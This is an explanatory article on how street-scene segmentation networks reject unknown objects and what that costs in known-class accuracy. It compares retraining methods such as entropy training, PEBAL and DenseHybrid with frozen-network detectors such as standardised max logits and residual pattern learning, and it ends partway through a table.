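# The trade-off between rejecting unknown objects and preserving accuracy on known classes in perception models

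## How a scene-parsing network handles objects it was not trained on

Scene parsing, also called semantic segmentation, assigns every pixel of an image one label from a fixed list of known classes, such as road, sidewalk, car or person. Developers of automated vehicles use it to turn a camera picture into a map of where the car can drive and what stands in its way. Streets also contain unknown objects, which are not on the list, such as a sofa that has slid off a truck. A network that cannot reject unknown objects will still give their pixels a label from the list. *The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (Blum, Sarlin and colleagues, 2019) shows an example in which a network that was then state of the art labelled a tiger "person" with high confidence.

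The usual remedy is to let the system reject a pixel by replacing its class label with "unknown". Rejection can reduce accuracy on known classes such as roads, cars and people. Researchers disagree about how large this loss is, how to measure it, and which network designs keep it small.

### Why the sofa gets a label

For each pixel, a network with K known classes computes K raw scores, the logits s₁ to s_K. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

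p_k = exp(s_k) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(s_K))

The network labels each pixel with the class that has the largest p_k. The probabilities of the known classes always sum to one, which leaves no probability for "none of these".

Suppose a toy network has only three classes, car, road and building, and one pixel of the sofa gets logits of 4, 2 and 1. The softmax probabilities are 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. The 0.844 measures only how "car" scored relative to the other two classes, not the chance that the sofa is a car. Subtracting 10 from every logit gives −6, −8 and −9 but leaves the probabilities unchanged, because the same factor cancels from the numerator and denominator. A pixel that matches every class badly can therefore get the same probabilities as a pixel that matches "car" well.

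### Adding an "unknown" label

To reject objects, the system needs an anomaly score for each pixel, which should be higher on unknown objects than on known classes. A common baseline uses the negative of the largest softmax probability, assuming that this probability tends to drop on unknown objects. In *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) argued that this baseline breaks down when several known classes look alike, because the network then splits an ordinary object's probability among them, which raises its anomaly score. They used the negative of the largest logit instead. In the sofa example, this score is −4 for the first pixel and 6 for the one that matches every class badly, so it separates the two pixels, which the softmax cannot do.

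In *Entropy Maximization and Meta Classification for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation*, Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk (2020) divided the entropy of a pixel's class probabilities, −Σ p_k log p_k, by log K, where K is the number of classes. The result ranges from 0, when one class has all the probability, to 1, when all classes are equally likely. Their system rejects a pixel when this value reaches a threshold t. The sofa pixel scores about 0.48, so the system rejects it when t is 0.3 but labels it a car when t is 0.7.

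A general method is to compute the ordinary labels and the anomaly scores side by side, then replace the ordinary label with "unknown" wherever the score exceeds a threshold, as Grcić and Šegvić (2023) do in *Hybrid Open-set Segmentation with Synthetic Negative Data*. The output then has K+1 possible labels, though the extra one has no logit. The pixels labelled "unknown" can include a good deal of ordinary street. Hendrycks and colleagues found that both the softmax score and the logit score were high along the outlines of known objects, the softmax score more so.

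### Measuring accuracy on the known classes

Most models in this literature are trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street images from 50 cities, mostly in Germany (Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues, *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*, 2016). Annotators labelled 5,000 of the images in fine detail, which took more than an hour and a half per image. Of these, 2,975 are for training, 500 for validation and 1,525 for testing. The annotators used 30 classes, but the benchmark leaves out the rarest and scores 19. They could also mark unclear regions as "void", and void pixels are ignored in training and scoring. The organisers withhold the test labels, so papers on rejection usually report accuracy on the 500 validation images.

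The standard score is intersection over union (IoU). For each class, IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN), where TP (true positives) is the number of pixels the network correctly assigns to the class, FP (false positives) is the number it wrongly assigns to the class, and FN (false negatives) is the number of the class's pixels it misses, all counted over the whole test set. Mean IoU (mIoU) is the average over classes.

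A test set might have 100 pixels: 60 road, 20 sidewalk and 20 car. The network labels 54 road pixels correctly and the other 6 as sidewalk. It labels 18 sidewalk pixels correctly and the other 2 as road, and it gets every car pixel right. Road scores 54/(54+2+6) = 0.871, sidewalk 18/(18+6+2) = 0.692 and car 1, which average to an mIoU of 0.854, although 92 of the 100 pixels are right. Small classes count as much as large ones in this average, so a few wrong pixels can lower it noticeably. Closed-set accuracy is this mIoU measured with rejection switched off and unknown pixels ignored.

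### Measuring rejection

At a given threshold, precision is the share of rejected pixels that are unknown, and recall is the share of unknown pixels that are rejected. Average precision (AP, or AUPRC in some papers) summarises precision across the range of recall. FPR95 is the share of known pixels wrongly rejected when the threshold is set to catch 95% of unknown pixels. Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, consider FPR95 more relevant to safety than AP.

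An older summary is the area under the ROC curve, which plots the share of unknown pixels caught against the share of known pixels wrongly rejected. The area equals the probability that a random unknown pixel scores higher than a random known one. It does not account for how rare unknown pixels are.

Chan and colleagues reported an area under the ROC curve of 0.98 on a road-hazard dataset called LostAndFound, but an AP of only 0.76. Unknown objects fill 0.7% of the pixels there, or 7,000 in a million. With their FPR95 of 0.09, the threshold that catches 95% of those unknown pixels (6,650) also rejects about 89,000 known ones, or about thirteen false alarms for each unknown pixel caught. These false alarms barely affect the ROC curve, which divides them by all 993,000 known pixels, but they greatly reduce precision, which compares them with the 6,650 unknown pixels caught.

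AP can also mislead, because one cow near the camera counts for more than a dozen boxes in the distance. Shoeb and colleagues therefore report scores per object as well, and the rankings differ. On one obstacle test, the method RbA has the highest AP, 95.12, but an object-level F1 score (which combines missed objects and false detections) of 57.44. Another method with an AP of 92.00 has an F1 of 78.40.

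### Where the unknown objects come from

Five collections supply most of the test objects, and they differ in what their labels cover.

- LostAndFound: Pinggera, Ramos and colleagues (2016), in *Lost and Found*, filmed 37 types of obstacle in 13 street scenarios and annotated 2,104 frames, but only for obstacles and free road.
- Fishyscapes: Blum and colleagues pasted objects such as sofas and cows into Cityscapes validation images and relabelled part of LostAndFound. The pasted images inherit full Cityscapes labels, as *Perception Datasets for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2023) notes, but the benchmark scores only unknown against known.
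- RoadAnomaly: Lis, Nakka and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting the Unexpected via Image Resynthesis*, gathered 60 web images of animals, rocks, lost tires and the like on or near roads, and labelled only the unexpected objects.
- SegmentMeIfYouCan: Chan, Lis and colleagues, in *SegmentMeIfYouCan*, offer 100 images with unknown objects anywhere in view and 327 with obstacles on the road, again without known-class labels.
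- StreetHazards: Hendrycks and colleagues placed 250 foreign objects, a sofa among them, in a driving simulator, with 5,125 training, 1,031 validation and 1,500 test images. The labels cover 12 known classes and the unknown objects.

Only StreetHazards, a simulated dataset, has scored labels for both known classes and unknown objects in the same images. Shoeb and colleagues say the shortage of such datasets is why researchers tend to measure rejection on one dataset and mIoU on another, usually Cityscapes. As a result, wrongly rejecting a road pixel on LostAndFound doesn't lower a network's score for "road".

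LostAndFound treats children and bicycles as obstacles, although Cityscapes has classes for people and bicycles, so a network that correctly labels a child "person" can be marked wrong. Both Fishyscapes and SegmentMeIfYouCan removed those scenes. AP figures are not comparable across datasets, because assigning pixels random scores gives an AP equal to the share of unknown pixels. Based on the pixel counts in *SegmentMeIfYouCan*, that share is about 14% on its 100-image track and 0.3% on its 327-image track.

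*Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) still compares methods on Fishyscapes, SegmentMeIfYouCan and RoadAnomaly, but results have improved a great deal. *Training-Free Out-Of-Distribution Segmentation With Foundation Models* (2025) ranks OodDINO first on RoadAnomaly, with an AP of 95.21 and an FPR95 of 2.11%, compared with 41.83 and 59.72% for SynBoost, a method from 2021.

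### Outlier exposure

Many of the strongest methods train on stand-ins for unknown objects. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) introduced this technique for whole images in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* and named it outlier exposure. Training minimises the ordinary loss on known data plus λ times a second loss on outliers from another dataset. For a classifier, the second loss pushes the softmax towards equal probabilities for all classes. The training outliers must not overlap with those in the test, or the test is weak evidence that the model can detect unknown objects. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, FPR95 fell from 34.9% to 9.5%. The researchers chose λ to keep the effect on classification accuracy negligible.

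In a street scene the outlier has to share the picture with known classes, so researchers paste it in. They cut an object out of a general photo collection such as COCO or ADE20K and lay it over a training image:

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · o

Here x is the street image, o is the image with the outlier in position, and m is a mask that is 1 on the outlier's pixels and 0 elsewhere. Grcić and Šegvić set the labels under the mask to void, so that a pasted sofa did not count as an example of road, and trained the anomaly score to be high there. Chan and colleagues instead mixed 297 whole COCO images into the 2,975 Cityscapes images in each pass through the data, after discarding every COCO image that contained a Cityscapes class.

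A pasted object often has the wrong lighting and a visible edge, so a network can learn to detect the edge instead of recognizing that the object is unfamiliar. Hendrycks and colleagues objected to Fishyscapes for this reason and built StreetHazards in response. Shoeb and colleagues left the pasted part of Fishyscapes out of their comparison because its construction resembles outlier exposure too closely. Even when the training outliers and test objects come from separate datasets, the test objects may not be entirely unfamiliar to the network. Chan and colleagues point out that their training outliers include cats and their test objects include dogs.

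### Two ways to lose a road pixel

Return to the 100 pixels, with their mIoU of 0.854, and follow two road pixels that the network labels correctly.

Outlier exposure changes the network's weights, and at one of these pixels the logit for sidewalk now slightly exceeds the logit for road. The IoU for road falls to 53/62 and the IoU for sidewalk to 18/27, because the sidewalk class has gained a false positive. The mIoU drops to 0.841. Closed-set accuracy fully reflects this loss from retraining.

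The other pixel lies on a patch of wet asphalt. Its label is still "road", but its anomaly score exceeds the threshold, so the system outputs "unknown". Closed-set accuracy misses this error because it is measured with rejection off. With rejection on and the first pixel left as it was, road's IoU again falls to 53/62 while sidewalk's stays at 18/26, giving an mIoU of 0.849. This drop is the rejection cost. Rejecting a road pixel lowers mIoU less than relabelling it as sidewalk, because it reduces road's IoU without adding a false positive to sidewalk. But rejected pixels may be far more numerous, as the 89,000 false alarms suggest.

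Early experiments show that retraining a network to handle unknown objects and turning on rejection can each reduce accuracy on known classes. In the 2019 Fishyscapes tests, Blum and colleagues trained a network with an extra class for void pixels, and its mIoU on Cityscapes fell from 80.3 to 70.4. Training it for high entropy on the same pixels lowered it only to 79.0, so the loss depends heavily on the retraining method. A year later, Chan and colleagues' retrained network lost one point, from 0.90 to 0.89, with rejection off. With rejection on, lowering the threshold to t = 0.3 had almost no further effect. At t = 0.2, the original network, which had not been retrained, lost 0.05, more than the 0.03 lost by the retrained one.

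Researchers take four positions on this trade-off. Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk would retrain the network on outliers and accept a small loss of accuracy in return for much better detection. Others keep the segmentation network's weights fixed and attach a separate detector, so there is no loss of accuracy from retraining. Supporters of mask classification would change the architecture so that the network predicts whole regions and classifies each region instead of each pixel. Grcić and Šegvić argue that closed-set accuracy does not capture most of the loss in performance, and they propose measuring it with open-mIoU, which is mIoU computed with rejection switched on.

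## The case for retraining the network and accepting a small loss

Ordinary training gives a segmentation network no examples of unknown objects, so nothing teaches it to score a sofa differently from a car. Supporters of retraining would supply those examples and accept slightly worse segmentation. When Chan and colleagues did this with a strong network, it lost one point of mIoU on Cityscapes, but its AP on LostAndFound rose from 0.46 to 0.76. The car still runs one network, no larger or slower than before. They called the result "a favorable trade-off in terms of safety". An overlooked crate can cause a crash, whereas losing one point of mIoU may not change how the car drives.

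### The entropy loss

Chan and colleagues took a network already trained on Cityscapes and continued its training with a new loss:

L = (1 − λ) · E_known[−log p_y] + λ · E_outlier[−(1/K) Σ log p_k]

E is an average over pixels, and y is a pixel's correct class. The weight λ, between 0 and 1, balances the loss on known pixels against the loss on outliers. For known pixels, the loss is the usual cross-entropy, which falls as the probability of the correct class rises. An outlier has no correct class, so its loss is the average of −log p_k over all K classes.

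That average is smallest when every class has the same probability. Because −log is a convex function, Jensen's inequality guarantees that the average of −log p_k is at least −log of the average p_k. The probabilities always sum to one, so their average is 1/K whatever the network computes. Therefore

−(1/K) Σ log p_k ≥ −log(1/K) = log K

with equality only when every p_k is 1/K. The entropy of the probabilities reaches its maximum, also log K, at the same point. Training on this loss thus raises the very quantity that Chan and colleagues compare with a threshold to reject a pixel.

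In the toy network, the sofa pixel has probabilities of 0.844 for car, 0.114 for road and 0.042 for building. Its outlier loss is 1.84, and the minimum is log 3 = 1.10. The slope of the loss with respect to each logit is p_k − 1/K, or 0.51 for car, −0.22 for road and −0.29 for building. A training step moves each logit against its slope, so the car logit falls and the other two rise. Because the slopes sum to zero, the loss evens out the logits but doesn't push their average down.

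### Four epochs of training

Chan and colleagues trained the network for only four epochs (passes through the Cityscapes training images). Each epoch included 297 COCO images, so they used at most 1,188 of the 46,751 available. They set λ to 0.9, which gives the outlier loss nine times the weight of the ordinary loss, but kept the learning rate low, at 0.00001.

The experiments used two networks: DeepLabv3+, a strong and widely used design, and DualGCN, which is lighter and weaker. DualGCN needed different settings, with λ at 0.25 and 11 epochs. The anomaly score is the entropy throughout, and mIoU is measured on the Cityscapes validation images.

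| Network | Rejection test | AP before → after | FPR95 before → after | mIoU before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3+ | LostAndFound | 0.46 → 0.76 | 0.35 → 0.09 | 0.90 → 0.89 |
| DeepLabv3+ | Fishyscapes | 0.28 → 0.81 | 0.18 → 0.05 | 0.90 → 0.89 |
| DualGCN | LostAndFound | 0.36 → 0.51 | 0.30 → 0.12 | 0.80 → 0.76 |
| DualGCN | Fishyscapes | 0.07 → 0.38 | 0.46 → 0.21 | 0.80 → 0.76 |

On LostAndFound, the retrained DeepLabv3+ wrongly rejected about 89,000 of every million known pixels. The original network would wrongly reject about 348,000 to catch the same share of unknown pixels.

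Applying better scoring methods to the original network gave a much lower AP than retraining it. The Mahalanobis method, which measures how far a pixel's internal features lie from those of the known classes, reached an AP of 0.48 on LostAndFound and 0.55 on Fishyscapes. Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network several times with random parts switched off, reached 0.55 on LostAndFound and 0.26 on Fishyscapes. Its mIoU of 0.88 was also lower than the retrained network's.

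Retraining also keeps inference fast. In *SegmentMeIfYouCan*, Chan and colleagues timed several methods on the same DeepLabv3+ network. The retrained version took no longer than the original with the plain softmax score. SynBoost, which adds further networks to resynthesise the image and compare the result with the input, took nearly twice as long, and the Mahalanobis method took 54 times as long.

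Training the network to be unsure about outliers made it slightly more sure about known classes on LostAndFound. The median entropy of unknown pixels, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.29 to 0.59, while that of known pixels fell slightly from 0.02. Chan and colleagues suggest that the outliers may act as a regulariser, meaning that they discourage the network from fitting chance patterns in its training data.

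But the success of retraining depends heavily on the choice of outliers, and a small loss of mIoU doesn't show that it has worked. Before turning to COCO, Chan and colleagues tried the void regions of Cityscapes as outliers. The retrained network got better at finding void objects in Cityscapes, and its segmentation hardly changed. On LostAndFound, however, its AP fell by 29 points to 0.17, because the entropy of ordinary pixels rose along with that of the obstacles.

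The DualGCN results are harder to defend. Retraining lowered the network's mIoU by about four points, and its AP on LostAndFound afterward was 0.51, barely above the 0.46 of DeepLabv3+ without retraining. Anyone able to run DeepLabv3+, the larger network, would do better to switch to it.

### PEBAL and the option to abstain

High entropy is an imperfect sign of an unknown object. A pixel where road meets sidewalk can have high entropy simply because it is hard to classify. *Pixel-wise Energy-biased Abstention Learning for Anomaly Segmentation on Complex Urban Driving Scenes* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2021) found that the entropy-trained network gave high anomaly scores to trees and bushes. Its method, PEBAL, adds a reject class to the known classes and varies the penalty for using it from pixel to pixel.

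PEBAL starts from the energy of a pixel, computed from the logits of the known classes:

E = −log(exp(s₁) + … + exp(s_K))

A large logit for any known class makes the energy low. The sofa pixel has an energy of −4.17, and the pixel that matches no class well has an energy of 5.83, so energy separates the two, as the largest logit does.

The abstention loss for a known pixel is

−log(p_y + p_reject / a), with a = E²

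Here p_y is the probability of the correct class and p_reject is the probability of the reject class. (The published formula uses the symbol for logits in both places, but it presumably means probabilities, since logits can be negative and the logarithm is defined only for positive numbers.) Probability given to the reject class counts for only 1/a of its value, so if the network gives all of a known pixel's probability to that class, the loss is log a.

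Further loss terms push the energy of known pixels below −12 and that of outliers above −6. Rejecting a known pixel outright gives a loss of 4.97 at an energy of −12, where a is 144, and 3.58 at −6, where a is 36. The loss from rejection is therefore lower where the energy already suggests an unknown object. A last term favours anomaly maps that are smooth and mostly empty. At test time the anomaly score is the energy itself, so the reject class is used only during training.

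On LostAndFound, Tian and colleagues reported an AP of 78.29 and an FPR95 of 0.81%, compared with 71.23 and 5.95% for the entropy-trained network. Training with the energy terms alone gave an AP of 70.24, and abstention with a fixed penalty gave 72.73. Combining the two raised AP to 77.19, and adding the smoothness term brought it to 78.29.

PEBAL also needed less retraining. Tian and colleagues changed only the 1.3 million parameters in the final classification block, whereas entropy training changed all 137.1 million. They reported that mIoU fell by 0.2 to 0.7 points.

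PEBAL also gets most of its benefit without varied training outliers, which matters because no training set can cover everything that might fall off a truck. Tian and colleagues trained it with outliers from a single COCO class, chosen at random, and repeated the experiment with six random seeds. Some of these classes, such as dining tables and laptops, have little to do with roads. The average AP on the Fishyscapes version of LostAndFound was 53.57, compared with 57.86 when they used three-quarters of the classes.

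### DenseHybrid and its three outputs

*DenseHybrid* (Grcić, Bevandić and Šegvić, 2022) combines two ways of spotting unknown objects, on the grounds that they fail on different objects. A classifier trained to tell known pixels from outliers draws an accurate boundary near its training outliers but can miss objects unlike any of them. A model of how likely each pixel is under the training data rarely fails on objects far from that data, but it often gives too high a likelihood to objects just outside it.

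DenseHybrid computes three outputs for each pixel from shared features:

- the usual class probabilities, P(y|x)
- the probability that the pixel is an outlier, P(outlier|x), from a small extra layer
- an unnormalised likelihood, p̂(x) = exp(s₁) + … + exp(s_K)

The logarithm of p̂ is PEBAL's energy with the sign reversed. To make it a true likelihood p(x), one would divide it by a constant Z, which requires a sum over every possible image. Nobody can compute that, but training on outliers makes it unnecessary. Grcić and colleagues want the likelihood to be high on known pixels and low on outliers, so they minimise

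E_known[−log p(x)] − E_outlier[−log p(x)]

Each average contains log Z once, with opposite signs, so it cancels. What remains is −E_known[log p̂(x)] + E_outlier[log p̂(x)]. On known pixels, log p̂ is always at least as large as the logit of the correct class, and ordinary cross-entropy training already raises that logit. Grcić and colleagues therefore leave the known-pixel part to the cross-entropy. The full loss is

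L = −E_known[log P(y|x) + log P(known|x)] − β · E_outlier[log P(outlier|x) − log p̂(x)]

where P(known|x) is 1 − P(outlier|x) and β sets the weight of the outliers.

Unlike the entropy loss, the likelihood part of this loss lowers every logit in a training step on an outlier, because the slope of log p̂ with respect to each logit is p_k, which is always positive. For the sofa, the slopes are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04.

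The anomaly score is log P(outlier|x) − log p̂(x). Suppose the sofa resembles none of the training outliers and the extra layer gives it an outlier probability of only 0.05. Its score is −3.00 − 4.17 = −7.17. A clear road pixel with logits of 2, 12 and 3 and an outlier probability of 0.01 scores −4.61 − 12.00 = −16.61. The sofa still scores 9.44 higher than the road pixel, despite its low outlier probability.

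In the later, extended version of this work, Grcić and Šegvić tested the parts separately on the Fishyscapes version of LostAndFound. The outlier probability alone had an AP of 46.5 and an FPR95 of 38.3%. The likelihood alone had 58.2 and 7.3%, and the combination had 60.5 and 6.0%. Most of the improvement over the outlier classifier therefore comes from the likelihood, which needs no extra layer. On a two-megapixel image, their segmentation network took 60.9 milliseconds and the whole method added 2.8, whereas SynBoost took more than a second.

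### Had the 0.90 network already seen the validation images?

The DeepLabv3+ that Chan and colleagues downloaded from Nvidia has a suspiciously high mIoU of 90.3% on the Cityscapes validation images. *Improving Semantic Segmentation via Video Propagation and Label Relaxation* (2018), in which Nvidia researchers described the network's training, reported 83.5% on the test images for the same type of network.

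The likely explanation is in an appendix by Tian and colleagues. The standard validation images come from Munster, Lindau and Frankfurt. For this network, Nvidia's team instead held out Mönchengladbach, Strasbourg and Stuttgart, which implies that they trained it on the standard validation images. A version trained on the standard split scored 81.8%. The split may not account for the whole gap, because that version also lacked two of the team's training techniques.

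So 0.90 overstates how well the network segments a new street. Memorisation may also distort the one-point drop, though this is less clear. Chan and colleagues retrained on the standard training images, which exclude the three validation cities, so the network may have lost some of what it had memorised about them. The drop would then overstate how much retraining reduces accuracy. But the network's logits for memorised pixels may have favoured one class so strongly that retraining rarely changed their labels, in which case the drop would understate the reduction.

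The test images allow a clean comparison because no network has trained on their labels. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2022) compared the methods on these images in *Residual Pattern Learning for Pixel-wise Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation* and found that entropy training lowered accuracy by 0.95 points. The drop on the validation images was almost the same, so the contaminated baseline inflated the accuracy but hardly affected the reported loss.

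PEBAL lost 1.27 points on the test images, well above the 0.2 to 0.7 that its developers had reported. It also lost more than entropy training did, despite changing about a hundredth as many parameters. Liu and colleagues were promoting a rival method that leaves the segmentation network frozen, but four of them had also worked on PEBAL and had little reason to make it look bad. The original figure may be lower because the network had memorised validation images, or because the two teams ran the evaluation differently.

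The gains in rejection don't depend on the contaminated network. Tian and colleagues also applied PEBAL to the network trained with the standard split and got an AP of 64.43 on the Fishyscapes version of LostAndFound, compared with 14.29 for the energy score without retraining.

### How general is the one-point loss?

The loss of about one point is for DeepLabv3+, and other networks have lost more. Grcić and Šegvić applied DenseHybrid and their own implementation of outlier exposure to a smaller network, LDN-121, on the simulated StreetHazards images. Outlier exposure uses the same uniform-probability idea as entropy training.

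| Retraining method | Network | Test images | mIoU lost (points) | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy training | DeepLabv3+ | Cityscapes validation | 1.0 | Chan and colleagues |
| Entropy training | DeepLabv3+ | Cityscapes test | 0.95 | Liu and colleagues |
| Entropy training | DualGCN | Cityscapes validation | about 4 | Chan and colleagues |
| Outlier exposure | LDN-121 | StreetHazards | 3.3 | Grcić and Šegvić |
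| PEBAL | DeepLabv3+ | Cityscapes test | 1.27 | Liu and colleagues |
| DenseHybrid | DeepLabv3+ | Cityscapes validation | 0.4 | Grcić and Šegvić |
| DenseHybrid | LDN-121 | StreetHazards | 2.0 | Grcić and Šegvić |

The 0.4 for DenseHybrid compares its mIoU of 81.0 with the 81.4 listed for methods that leave the segmentation network unchanged.

The smaller networks lost two to four points. This fits a common explanation, which Grcić and Šegvić mention, that detecting anomalies uses some of the network's capacity, since a smaller network has less to spare. The evidence is thin, however, because the StreetHazards rows differ in dataset as well as network. An older method that trains an outlier detector alongside the segmentation scored 66.6 on StreetHazards, while the network without any such training scored 65.0. Part of these differences may therefore come from how each team trained its network.

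The loss function matters too. On StreetHazards, outlier exposure lowered mIoU by 3.3 points and raised AP from 7.5 to 14.6, which is a poor trade-off. DenseHybrid lowered mIoU by 2.0 points and reached an AP of 30.2. These mIoU drops count only changed labels, not known-class pixels wrongly rejected as unknown.

The gain in rejection also varies by method and dataset. Liu and colleagues tested the DeepLabv3+ versions of these methods on several validation sets. On the small road obstacles of SegmentMeIfYouCan, entropy training reached an AP of 94.14 and DenseHybrid 89.49, but PEBAL reached only about 10, below the 34.44 of the energy score on the original network. On the Fishyscapes version of LostAndFound, DenseHybrid reached 69.79, PEBAL 58.81 and entropy training 41.31. The obstacle set has only 30 images, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but the results show that a method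 can work well on one kind of street scene and fail on another.

The case for retraining is therefore strongest for a large network and a loss function that has worked on the kind of scene where the car will drive. In those conditions, retraining has greatly improved rejection while lowering mIoU by a point. The results for DualGCN, and for PEBAL on small obstacles, are good reasons not to assume the same trade-off elsewhere.

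### Retraining in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still train the segmentation network itself to reject unknown objects. *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation via Wasserstein-Based Evidential Uncertainty* (2025) describes a DeepLabv3+ trained on Cityscapes with a loss that combines segmentation and uncertainty. The network averaged 72.17% mIoU, but it was a smaller version than the one Chan and colleagues used, so comparing the two scores doesn't isolate the uncertainty loss's effect on accuracy.

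*Open-World Semantic Segmentation with Sensitivity Modeling* (2026) disputes that accuracy on the known classes need fall at all. Its method trains an additional decoder and several anomaly losses together with the segmentation, for 500 epochs on Cityscapes. The paper reports that these additions act as a regulariser and improve accuracy on the known classes. Chan and colleagues suspected a similar effect when the entropy of known pixels fell, but their method adjusted weights already tuned for segmentation alone, whereas this network learns both tasks together.

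Researchers have also applied this approach to laser scanners, which record a scene as points in space. *Learning to Identify Out-of-Distribution Objects for 3D LiDAR Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) trains the segmentation network with additional losses for anomaly detection and compares its accuracy on known classes with a standard baseline's. The paper attributes a drop in accuracy on the nuScenes dataset to the dataset's sparser scans, which may make it harder to build reliable prototypes, or typical examples, of the known classes.

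Other recent work avoids retraining, partly because many researchers now build on foundation models, large networks trained on very broad collections of images and used mainly for their general-purpose features. *A Likelihood Ratio-Based Approach to Segmenting Unknown Objects* (2024) argues that retraining typically disrupts those features, and adds a small module for unknown objects instead. *Training-Free Out-Of-Distribution Segmentation With Foundation Models* requires no training for rejection. Neither does *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving*, which presents this as a practical advantage because a developer can add the method to an existing segmentation system without changing the network.

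## The case for leaving the segmentation network frozen

If the predicted class labels come from frozen weights, they stay the same, so closed-set accuracy cannot fall. Supporters of freezing therefore see no reason to give up even one point of mIoU for better detection. They compute the anomaly score separately, either from values the network already produces or with a small added module trained on outliers.

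A developer can also improve or remove such a detector without changing any labels. The argument leaves open how well a detector can find unknown objects when it must rely on features that the network learned for another purpose.

### Scores from a finished network

The simplest detectors involve no training at all. The largest softmax probability and the largest logit, with the sign reversed, are both scores of this kind. *Standardized Max Logits* (2021) adds a correction, because a network's largest logit tends to be higher for some classes than for others. For each class c, the method computes the mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c of the largest logit over the training pixels that the network labels c. A new pixel with that label then gets

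z = (largest logit − μ_c) / σ_c

and a low z marks it as possibly unknown.

Suppose the largest logit averages 9 for cars, with a standard deviation of 1.5, and 4.5 for fences, with a standard deviation of 1. The sofa pixel, which the network labels "car" with a logit of 4, gets a z of −3.33, while an ordinary fence pixel with the same logit gets −0.5. Standardising therefore separates two pixels that have identical raw logits. The method then replaces the scores along class boundaries with those of nearby pixels and smooths the result, which reduces false alarms along the outlines of known objects.

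*Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* lists results for all three scores on real photographs:

| Score | Fishyscapes LostAndFound, AP / FPR95 | RoadAnomaly, AP / FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability | 6.02 / 45.63% | 20.59 / 68.44% |
| Largest logit | 18.77 / 38.13% | 24.44 / 64.85% |
| Standardised largest logit | 36.55 / 14.53% | 25.82 / 49.74% |

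The improvement from row to row is not reliable. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, which used DeepLabv3+, the plain softmax score had an AP of 40.34 on the same version of LostAndFound, while the standardised logits had 22.74. On the small obstacles of SegmentMeIfYouCan, the standardised logits had an FPR95 of 91.31%, compared with 3.8% for the softmax.

All three scores are also limited because they depend only on the logits and the label. If a horse-drawn carriage and a real car both get logits of 12, 2 and 1 for car, road and building, any such score must be the same for both, whatever its formula. Liu and colleagues say the main weakness of such scores is that the hardest unknown objects share patterns with known classes, so the network is not uncertain about them. A better detector has to use information from an earlier stage of the network.

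### Residual pattern learning

Liu and colleagues' method, residual pattern learning (RPL), does this with a side block attached to a frozen DeepLabv3+. In DeepLabv3+, a backbone turns the image into a map with 4,096 numbers, or features, at each position. A second block, called ASPP, examines the surroundings of each position at several scales and condenses the result to 256 features. The network then appends 48 features carrying finer detail from an early layer, and a final head turns the resulting 304 features into 19 class logits.

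RPL adds a second route through the same head:

1. The frozen network runs as usual, and its logits s = head(a) give the labels. Here a stands for the 304 numbers.
2. The side block reads the backbone's 4,096 numbers and computes a residual r, which also has 304 numbers. The block copies the design of ASPP and starts from some of its trained weights.
3. The system adds r to a and runs the frozen head again, which gives new logits ŝ = head(a + r).
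4. The energy of the new logits, which is PEBAL's score too, serves as the anomaly score after some smoothing.

The residual should barely change the head's output on a road pixel, but on a sofa pixel it should move the features so that the head gives no class a large logit. The residual does not affect the label, which still comes from step 1.

Only the side block learns. Its training images are Cityscapes scenes with COCO objects pasted in, and the loss for a known pixel is

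L_known = −log p̂_c + (H(p) − H(p̂))²

Here p and p̂ are the class probabilities without and with the residual, H is entropy, and c is the class the frozen network chose. The target is the network's own label rather than the annotators' label, so if the network mistakes a stretch of sidewalk for road, the block learns to repeat the mistake. Liu and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation, that their training does not reduce the network's existing uncertainty about known pixels.

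For an outlier pixel with energy E, the loss is

L_outlier = max(−E, 0)

and the total is L_known + 0.05 · L_outlier. If the residual were zero, the sofa pixel would have an energy of −4.17 and a loss of 4.17. The pixel that matches every class badly, with an energy of 5.83, would have no loss. Training therefore pushes the logits of an outlier down until its energy reaches zero, and then stops. PEBAL needed two energy limits, −12 and −6, which someone had to choose. This loss has no such limits, though the weight of 0.05 is still a choice.

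A block trained with outliers only in German city streets may raise false alarms on a country road. Liu and colleagues therefore added a contrastive loss, which compares the block's features at sampled pixels. It pulls the features of outlier pixels towards one another, does the same for ordinary pixels, and pushes the two groups apart. Some of the pixels come from unaltered COCO photographs, so the block also learns to separate the two groups outside city streets.

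Training the side block updates 30.89 million parameters, compared with 137.1 million when the whole network is trained with the entropy method. The mIoU on the Cityscapes test images did not change, because the segmentation network was frozen.

### Detection with the network frozen

In their table of RoadAnomaly results, Liu and colleagues report an FPR95 of 17.74% and an AP of 71.60 for RPL, against 44.58% and 45.10 for PEBAL. That gap is probably too large, because their text gives the improvement over PEBAL as only 10.54 points of FPR95 and 9.24 points of AP. These smaller improvements fit the PEBAL results that *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Hölle, Kellermann and Belagiannis, 2025) lists for the same dataset, an FPR95 of 28.29% and an AP of 62.37. Most likely, the table shows PEBAL with a smaller backbone.

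Nearly all of RPL's lead over the stronger PEBAL comes from the contrastive loss. Without that loss, RPL had an FPR95 of 30.66% and an AP of 63.02, about level with PEBAL. The frozen design by itself therefore matched retraining on this dataset, which is still a good result for a method that leaves every predicted label unchanged.

Liu and colleagues also ran a more direct test, training the side block with the losses that others had used to retrain the network.

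| Loss | Validation images | Retrained network, AP / FPR95 | Frozen network with side block, AP / FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
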